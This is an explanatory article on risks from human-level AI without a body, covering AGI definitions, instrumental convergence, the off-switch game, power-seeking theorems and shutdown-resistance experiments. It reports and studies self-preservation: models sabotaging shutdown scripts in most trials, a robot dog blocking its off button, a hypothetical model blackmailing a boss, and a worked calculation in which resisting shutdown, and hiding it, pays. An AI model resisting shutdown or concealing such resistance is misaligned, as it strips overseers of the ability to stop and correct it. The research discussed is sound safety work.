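# Risks from a human-level artificial intelligence without a physical body

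## What a human-level AI without a body is

A human-level artificial intelligence is a computer system that does most intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled person. Many researchers and companies call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Such a system could run entirely in a data centre, without a physical body, and interact with the world through text, images, code and network connections. Some people fear that it could do humanity lasting harm. Others answer that people can always unplug a program that has no body. Who is right depends on several questions, the first of which is what sort of system they are arguing about.

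In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky offers a convenient test: the AI has no body but can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". A remote employee can answer messages, join calls, write software, analyse data, buy things and hire people. She cannot carry a crate or change a fuse in a distant office, but she can pay somebody to do it. Earlier arguments, such as those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, relied on superintelligence, meaning abilities vastly beyond any human's. Karnofsky deliberately set the level lower to show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence.

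The computer scientist Andrew Ng arrived at nearly the same standard for an unrelated reason, to reduce hype about AGI. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of work for either a computer or a skilled professional. The test subject gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. It might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional. The judge keeps the job secret until the test begins, so developers cannot tune a system to it as they can to a published benchmark.

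### How definitions of AGI treat physical tasks

The remote-worker test leaves out manual work, and so do most of the well-known definitions of AGI. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), written for Google DeepMind, compares nine of them and finds that most concern cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, meant a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. On the paper's own scale, a "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Physical skills make a system more general on this view, but AGI does not require them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, follows the paper in not requiring physical skills.

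*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten components, including mathematics and long-term memory, each worth 10 per cent. It deliberately excludes motor skills and touch, because the aim is to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

OpenAI's charter is less clear about whether AGI needs a body. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and much valuable work is manual, so a literal reader would expect robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind framework, is also less clear on this point than its predecessor.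 It divides intelligence into ten faculties, and one of them, the ability to produce outputs, includes control of a body or robot as well as control of a keyboard and mouse.

A few definitions of AGI do require a body. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus includes cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tasks for an AGI. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world. The separate term suggests that "AGI" alone has largely come to mean desk work.

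Some researchers object to leaving out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, say that Morris and colleagues don't explain the omission, and they regard ranking the mental above the physical as a value judgement. Morris and colleagues do note that machines lag behind in physical abilities, but the state of robotics hardly shows which tasks ought to count. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that a definition confined to cognitive tasks seems to leave out walking and therefore is not general. Both criticisms are about whether the word "general" is justified. They matter less for a study of danger, because it is harder to argue that a system without a body is dangerous, and if it could cause a catastrophe, so could the same system with robots.

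The definitions also differ in which people they use as the standard. Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and they distinguish a system that beats the median on all ten faculties from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. Karnofsky supposes an AI with skills like those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and traders. An AI that matched the median adult could meet some definitions of AGI but lack the skills his argument depends on.

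### Weights, instances and agents

An AI without a body still runs on physical hardware, so "disembodied" is a slightly misleading word. A present-day AI model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone with access can copy. To run the model, an operator loads the file onto chips, which turn an input into an output through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Each running copy is called an instance. Many instances can run at the same time on different work, and Karnofsky estimates that the computing power needed to create the first human-level system could then run several hundred million instances of it.

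An instance that only answers questions can do little directly. Developers turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, by adding software around it. This software passes the model's output to a tool, such as a web browser or an email account, feeds the result back into the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test the whole assembly, including its instructions and tools. They admit that this is awkward, because the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has better instructions and tools, as if a person became cleverer on being handed a calculator. For assessing danger, the whole assembly is plainly the right thing to examine, because the model's weights cannot send an email without the software around them.

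A human-level AI without a body still depends on physical hardware. It runs on chips that sit in buildings, use electricity and wear out. The chips, the buildings and the power supply need maintenance, repair and eventually replacement, which Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, compared to a living body's battle with entropy in a January 2026 essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. What Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population would have to do this work with robots and no people. A disembodied AI therefore has one or more physical locations, but it lacks a body of its own with which to sense things and move about.

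### The objection that intelligence needs a body

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that senses and moves. If it is right, the system just described could not exist, or could never be as clever as a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for this view to AI researchers in 1991, and Wang (2008), in *Embodiment*, divides the argument into two requirements. First, an intelligent system has to work in the real world, where conditions are uncertain and keep changing, because otherwise its designers can cheat by simplifying the problem. Second, its symbols have to be grounded in some physical contact with things, because otherwise the words inside a machine would lead only to other words, as in a dictionary.

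*Embodiment as a Necessary A Priori of General Intelligence* (Kremelberg, 2019) surveys neuroscience findings on how the body contributes to the development of higher thought in people, including language, and concludes that AGI will also need a physical body. A more radical version of this argument comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. It uses the idea of the "lived body", which holds that having a subjective point of view requires a body, perhaps one of living flesh. *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, published in The Philosopher, discusses this idea.

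Wang replies that a laptop already has a body, which is its hardware. Its keyboard and touch-pad are sensors, its screen and speaker are actuators, and its network connection is both. The current that carries a chatbot's words is as physical as the light entering a robot's camera, and the people who type to it are at least as real as the floor a robot rolls over. Wang grants that robots are special in one respect, which is that they interact with the world with no human in between. The world is harder to deal with than users, who learn to put up with a program's restrictions.

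Wang therefore counts a system as embodied if it adapts to its own experience and copes with realistic uncertainty, whether or not it has a robot body. The old symbolic programs failed this test because their designers fixed the meaning of each symbol in advance. In Wang's own program, NARS, "Garfield" means whatever the program has learned about Garfield, such as that he is a lazy cat in a comic strip. Input from a camera would add to a concept that already has meaning.

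This refutes the claim that software has no contact with the world. It is less effective against Kremelberg's argument, since Wang concedes that different bodies lead to different concepts, and a system that has only read about cats may have gaps that a written exam on cats would not reveal. But Kremelberg's evidence is about how humans come to think, and applying it to machines is an extrapolation. If that extrapolation is correct, Morris and colleagues suggest, experience in a body might be necessary on some routes to AGI without being part of what AGI is. A developer could train a model on what robots sense and do, and still run the finished model on a server. The lived body bears on whether a machine has experiences, but a remote worker's output can be good or bad whether or not the worker has experiences.

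Part of the objection still holds, because an AI's success at desk work doesn't show that it can act directly on the physical world. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which people find easy, is hard for computers, while chess turned out to be much easier for them. A system might pass every test at a desk, be hopeless with a robot arm, and still be human-level in Karnofsky's sense.

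### What AI systems could do in late 2026

The best evidence against the strong form of the objection is the amount of remote work that AI systems without bodies already do. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 full marks on mathematics tests ranging from arithmetic to calculus. GPT-4 had scored four out of ten. These tests covered school-level material, and newer systems can do much harder mathematics. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories and 57 per cent overall.

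A year later, AI agents were similarly uneven at software and research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 21 November 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its agents. Without human help, they complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They complete 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

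Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to the remote-worker test. They gave AI models tasks that people regularly do at their research institute, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. In October 2026 the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial by their colleague Anson Ho.

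These results are strong evidence that a system does not need a body to do a professional's work. They do not establish that any system can yet do the whole of such a job. An employee who met two-thirds of the requirements would need a colleague to meet the rest, and the tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations include a task that at least five benchmark questions address. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of the 89 occupations for health-care practitioners.

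Ability scores also don't measure how a system will behave in use. Burnell and colleagues call these behavioral tendencies propensities. They include the system's willingness to take risks and how far it is aligned with human values, and Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure them separately. An argument about catastrophe has to cover both ability and propensities, because a very able system that tends to do harm poses a different risk from one that doesn't.

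### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

"Catastrophe" needs to be defined as carefully as "human-level". Karnofsky describes a literal defeat, in which AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the worst cases into three outcomes.

Extinction means that no human being is left alive. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. This is a severe standard because people live all over the globe, and some depend far less on modern infrastructure than others. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A society that recovers after centuries, even in a quite different form, has not collapsed irreversibly. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation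 and every realistic means of regaining it, even if they are numerous, healthy and rich. Handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can take the decisions back.

Extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment can overlap, but none of them automatically leads to another, and each calls for different evidence. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to the last scattered survivors, and someone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors never rebuild. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, through a long series of individually sensible delegations, so someone who predicts it has to show why nobody could reverse them. Sienicki and Sienicki are strict about permanence throughout, and don't treat a society's failure to recover by a certain date as proof that it never will.

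### What a threat model has to explain

A threat model is an explicit account of how a harm could come about, including who or what acts, why, by what means and past which safeguards. Writing one down is useful because a story of catastrophe can be gripping overall even when one of its steps is weak. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step of a pathway does not automatically support the others. For example, excellent mathematics is evidence of a system's capability, but it doesn't show how much the system may do without approval, which accounts and machines it can access, how long it can keep operating, or how good the safeguards around it are. Some routes to disaster don't require all of these factors. A system with little autonomy could still help a malicious person, and competing companies could cause great harm by deploying unsafe systems that have no aim of harming anyone.

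In his essay, Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems are trying to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. A full threat model for a human-level AI without a body also has to explain why the system would act against people. It has to cover what the system could do with skills no greater than a capable person's, and how it would reach laboratories, power stations and weapons from a data centre. Since people own the data centre and pay for its electricity, the threat model also has to cover what could stop the system and why that might fail.

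## Why a system with a goal might avoid being switched off

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with goals will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and improve their own abilities unless their designers specifically counteract these tendencies. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in 2012. It is the best-known account of why an AI might work against its operators, and it doesn't assume any hostility towards them.

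A system that plans how to do a task compares possible actions by how likely each is to get the task done. A shutdown partway through usually leaves the task unfinished, because a system that is off can't act. If the system's model of the world includes its off switch, it will therefore rate plans in which nobody uses the switch above plans in which somebody does. This gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. The argument doesn't depend on what the task is, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a trivial one: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

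Staying on is an instrumental goal, meaning something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) gives the example of a runner who buys new trainers to complete a marathon. Trainers are no use to a chess player, but Bostrom claims that a few instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The usual list includes survival, resources, better cognitive abilities and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Omohundro illustrated the last of these with an agent that loves books. If someone reprogrammed it to burn books, it would destroy what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

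*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often discover they have given a system the wrong goal only when they see what it does. They would then try to switch it off or change the goal, and a system with these instrumental goals would have a reason to resist both.

### A worked example

Let V be the value of finishing the task, by whatever measure the system uses to compare plans. Let s be the chance that people shut it down before it finishes, q the chance that resisting would work, and c the value the system would give up by resisting, in the same units as V.

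Suppose a system values finishing its task at V, and people try to shut it down with probability s. If it doesn't resist, it finishes with probability 1 − s, so its expected value is (1 − s)V. If it resists, each shutdown attempt fails with probability q, which adds s·q·V to its expected value, but resisting also reduces its expected value by c. The total is (1 − s)V + s·q·V − c, so resisting has the higher expected value when s·q·V is greater than c.

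Suppose a system values achieving its goal at 100 and will achieve it unless it is switched off, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Without resistance, the expected value is 90. Suppose also that resisting would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing a shutdown, which adds 5 to the expected value, but would itself reduce that value by 2. The expected value with resistance is then 90 + 5 − 2 = 93, so a system that maximises expected value resists.

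Now suppose the designers subtract 4 points for any resistance. The total deduction for resisting rises to 6, resisting is worth only 89, and the system leaves the switch alone. But this depends on the designers noticing the resistance. If they catch half of all attempts, the expected penalty is 2, the total deduction is 4, and resisting is again the better choice. The penalty also gives the system a reason to hide what it does.

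A task with a natural end can reverse the result without any penalty. If the job takes an hour and the chance of a shutdown in that hour (s) is 1 per cent, resisting gains half a point and loses 2. After the job is done, a shutdown can no longer interfere with it. An instruction such as "keep this website online" has no end. Over a long enough period, somebody will almost certainly want to switch the system off, so s approaches 1 and the gain from resisting approaches 50. A human-level AI doing a remote worker's job would probably have both kinds of task.

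Instrumental convergence implies only that s·q·V is above zero for most tasks. Whether s·q·V exceeds c depends on the values of these variables, some of which designers control.

### The off-switch game

In the example, a shutdown is purely a loss to the system. But people may switch a machine off because it is doing something they don't want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a system that takes this into account.

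The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but doesn't know for certain whether the action would.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will say yes in the 60 per cent of cases where the value is positive, which average 30, and no in the rest, which gives zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than booking at once,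 because Alice refuses whenever the booking would be bad for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human to decide is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A confident robot still benefits from waiting, but by less. If Rob's range runs from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

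Occasional errors in Alice's answers can wipe out this small advantage. Neth supposes that her answer sometimes fails to reflect what she prefers, because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself. If that happens with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so an error rate above about 1.2 per cent makes it better for Rob to book without asking. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot with badly mistaken beliefs about people would do the same calculation and override a sensible adult. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but Neth objects that they would now have to get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which is presumably just as hard.

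Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because such a robot would be useless. Uncertainty is necessary when people make mistakes, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it reduces the robot's usefulness more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from. This is discouraging for designers of a system meant to do most intellectual work.

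The result can also fail when the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI helping someone to delete files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, while the AI knows only which version the deletion code was written for. Old code on the old system is worth 3 and new code on the new system is worth 5. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, at −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, at −5. All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always asks before running the code, the best the pair can average is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. Both do better when the AI sometimes bypasses her, because it has information that she lacks. A human-level AI that has read thousands of documents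 nobody else has looked at would often have such information. If the AI could tell her everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to her without making either of them worse off. It would not need to defer to her if she could instead tell it everything she had observed. Garber and colleagues also show that limited communication can make the AI defer less often than no communication would.

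Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted another gap themselves, which is that the robot in their game can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision. If the robot could learn about them elsewhere, say from her emails, its best plan might be to disable the switch, read the emails and then decide. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

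The game is better read as a proposal for building AI than as a description of existing AI. Neth points out that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected benefit. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One rival proposal, which is Thornley's and is summarised in *The Veto Variable*, is to build an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent would never give up anything for more running time, so the gain s·q·V would drop out of its calculations, and it wouldn't need to be uncertain about anything.

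### The power-seeking theorems

The coffee example suggests that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something similar. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

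They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across a range of reward functions it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is a state, not the chance of shutdown. V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't control it. γ, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

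In a small example of how the proof works, an agent can settle permanently in one of three states (shutdown, A or B), and only its long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3, one to each state. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four.

The theorems extend this counting to much larger environments. If one branch's options include a copy of another's, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the branch with more options as favour the other. Shutdown offers only one option, so agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the real scoring system.

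The assumptions are demanding. The environment has to be finite and have the right symmetries, the agent has to observe it fully, and its policy has to be optimal, which policies learned in complex environments rarely are. "Most" means most rearrangements, each counted equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than choosing at random. They only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Turner says on his website, turntrout, that he now considers the focus on optimal policies misleading. He prefers a later paper that replaces optimality with "retargetability", roughly how easily someone could redirect the process that selects the agent's behaviour towards different outcomes.

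In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to judging danger by counting how many possible arrangements of values favour a harmful act. Rearranging the values of someone who helps an old lady across the street could, in principle, make them prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the possible actions, most rearrangements favour a crime, but the helper is no more dangerous than before. Their upbringing made such values unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI.

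Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would make the danger easy to fix. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same. But that reply would also weaken the original argument about shutdown, because it implies that the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do.

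These objections seem right about forecasting, since the theorems don't give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. But the theorems do show that a preference for staying on can come from the structure of a problem, even without a survival instinct. The simple inequality still holds despite Thorstad's criticism, because it concerns a system with a particular unfinished task and doesn't involve counting possible goals.

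### From staying on to taking control

Avoiding shutdown is far less drastic than disempowering humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to an agent, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to a catastrophic degree. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the worked example, an agent that cared about people would include harm to them in c, which could be enormous for drastic kinds of resistance.

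The philosopher Dmitri Gallow disputes the same step in his paper *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow agrees that very intelligent agents may tend to favour choices that keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans may close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming much more about what it desires.

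Gallow's result supports the narrower claim that a system with a goal might avoid being switched off, since a system that is off has no options. To conclude that the system would disempower people, one would also have to show that they would keep trying to switch it off and that it could avoid shutdown only by removing their power to do so. Sometimes less drastic methods would be enough, such as finishing its task sooner or persuading the operator to wait. Gallow and Thorstad are therefore right that the catastrophic conclusion needs extra premises about a system's goals and situation, which a general argument about goals doesn't supply.

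### Must someone build in self-preservation?

Yann LeCun has long maintained that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone builds one in. He discussed the subject in a 2015 interview, when he was head of AI research at Facebook. Evolution made people fear death, and in his view those who expect the same of a machine are projecting. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as an example of this criticism.

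Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that the argument never relied on an instinct. A robot could be indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and still avoid death whenever death would stop it from reaching its goal. This is a good answer to the claim that self-preservation has to be programmed explicitly, but LeCun is still right that the outcome depends on what designers build. A system that doesn't plan, or that gives enough weight to obeying a shutdown command, won't behave like the robot fetching coffee.

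### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is right, a system's intelligence would not by itself lead it to notice that its goal was foolish or cruel and let people correct it. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that makes as many paperclips as possible and uses up the Earth, including its people, as raw material.

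Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in a 2022 paper that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal. But the claim that AI will surpass humans and escape their control relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to question their own goals. An AI with that ability might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

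One reply is that the ability to question a goal doesn't determine whether a system would replace it, or with what. People who reflect carefully on their values still disagree. Another reply is that resisting shutdown requires only skill at achieving goals. A system that could do a remote worker's job could work out that a shutdown would interrupt its work, even if it had never reflected on its purpose.

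Thorstad offers some counterevidence. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models don't take instructions as literally as the old thought experiments assumed. It is weaker evidence about how they act, since a model can give the right answer in a conversation and still do something else as an agent in the middle of a long task.

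### The frame problem

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raises a more radical objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). It rests on the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every consequence of every possible action to find the ones that matter. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The problem is far worse in the real world, where an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclip production would have to consider termites, lightning, rust and an endless list of other obstacles, and how its remedies for each would interact.

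Heylighen argues that a machine that maximised a single goal would get lost in the search for ways to achieve it long before it became powerful enough to exterminate anyone. Living things avoid this problem because their values direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models avoid it, he argues, by generating plausible continuations learned from human writing, from which they absorb human values as well as knowledge. He concludes that their intelligence and values are not independent, contrary to the orthogonality thesis, and that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest feeding people into it.

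The shutdown argument doesn't require perfect optimisation, which the frame problem rules out. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. Similarly, a system can notice an obstacle its operator has just mentioned without listing every possible obstacle. Learning from human writing may make that easier, because people often write about protecting unfinished work. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that some models have already tried to avoid shutdown in tests, though OpenAI's o1 did so in only a small share of runs where testers had strongly prompted it to achieve its goal at all costs.

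Heylighen also concedes more than the conclusion suggests. He allows that a model trying to save a user from dismissal might blackmail the user's boss with incriminating information it had dug up. The model would then be pursuing a harmful instrumental goal for the sake of an ordinary, helpful aim. Heylighen expects guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse unethical steps, to prevent the obvious cases. He may be right, but people's safety would then depend on that training, and the frame problem would not protect them if it worked badly.

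## What shutdown experiments have found

A system that values finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, but only experiments can show how often existing systems act on that reason. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the best-known experiment, in which the group Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The models were notified of a shutdown that conflicted with finishing their task.

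The model works through a list of easy maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, a message warns that the next use of the command will shut the machine down. The model can run the command and leave the list unfinished, or it can interfere with the shutdown and carry on. A trial counts as resistance if the model goes on to answer later problems.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should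 go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. Developers generally intend the system prompt to carry more authority. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98). That figure probably belongs to an instruction in the system prompt, because none of the user-message figures comes near it.

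### Google DeepMind's counter-experiment

After Palisade published its first results in 2025, a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models tried to find out why the models had resisted shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the team's modified version of the test, run first on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user tells the model to keep requesting tasks until it receives the word "Done", and then to submit its answers. On its third request, the model learns that the next one will shut it down, so a model that obeys never gets to submit anything.

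The team counted only an immediate request for the next task as compliance. When the instructions hadn't mentioned a shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 episodes. The other 93 per cent weren't necessarily sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, and episodes in which it looked around before complying still counted as failures. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' percentages aren't comparable.

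Next, the team told Gemini in the first message that it might receive a shutdown notice and had to comply. Compliance rose to 84 per cent. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the main task or at least keep its progress. The team then stated that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and compliance reached 100 per cent over 1,000 episodes. It stayed at 100 per cent when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 episodes.

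In a final version, the shutdown notice arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions.

The successful instructions also told the model to keep requesting tasks. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so some of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may come from clarifying how to comply. A run of 1,000 episodes without a failure is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work in other settings.

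A small replication published by BlueDot, which offers courses on AI safety, supports Google DeepMind's position. In 100 runs with Palisade's code and its instruction to allow the shutdown, o4-mini resisted about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in 100 runs with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

### Ambiguity or instrumental reasoning

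Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance to shutdown but often didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and found it less effective than the wording Google DeepMind had written. But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, on which Palisade's clarifications had the least effect.

Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade's warning that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions". Google DeepMind largely accepts this. It regards the behaviour as a sign of accident risk, meaning harm that results from unclear instructions and that neither the user nor the model intended, but it denies that the test gives much evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

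A commenter on Google DeepMind's post read the same data differently. The commenter argued that a model might work out that staying on would help with its task but give more weight to an explicit instruction, so its obedience would not show that the instrumental reasoning was absent. The commenter also doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful act that might help with some goal.

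A member of the team replied that a model may resist shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task, or because training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. On this view, the experiment is evidence only of the first reason, and people can address that by stating in plain language which limits take priority over the goal. The commenter was not reassured, because a system that worked out afresh in every session that staying on was useful would be nearly as dangerous as one with a permanent tendency to preserve itself.

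The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can explain all of its results. A system that cares only about its task gains nothing by resisting once it has submitted its answers, so the instrumental argument also implies full compliance in the final version of the test. A clear statement that shutdown comes first gives a system that values obedience more reason not to resist. Google DeepMind's results are therefore good evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, but much weaker evidence against the instrumental argument.

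People also disagree about how ambiguous the original instructions were. Another commenter compared the forewarned model to someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to let anyone who asks take their pen, but who hides it. The team compared it instead to an escape-room player who hears an announcement that taking the key will end the game and assumes that this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports the team's comparison. In 89 per cent of the episodes in which it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge.

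### Tests closer to ordinary work

If the puzzle-like setting explains some of the resistance, more realistic tests should produce less of it. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* tested the same conflict in a real room. A language model controlled a robot dog assigned to patrol, and a large red button would shut the robot down. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 60 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer but did not end it in simulation. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to maths problems, although this test kept the same conflict between a job and a shutdown.

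*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of coding work, including real conversations between software developers and an AI assistant. It also addresses the risk, ignored in the earlier tests, that a stop order might be a forgery planted in a file. An agent shouldn't obey everyone who tells it to stop, so the agents in *ShutdownMod* can check a digital signature to confirm that a request comes from the authorised operator.

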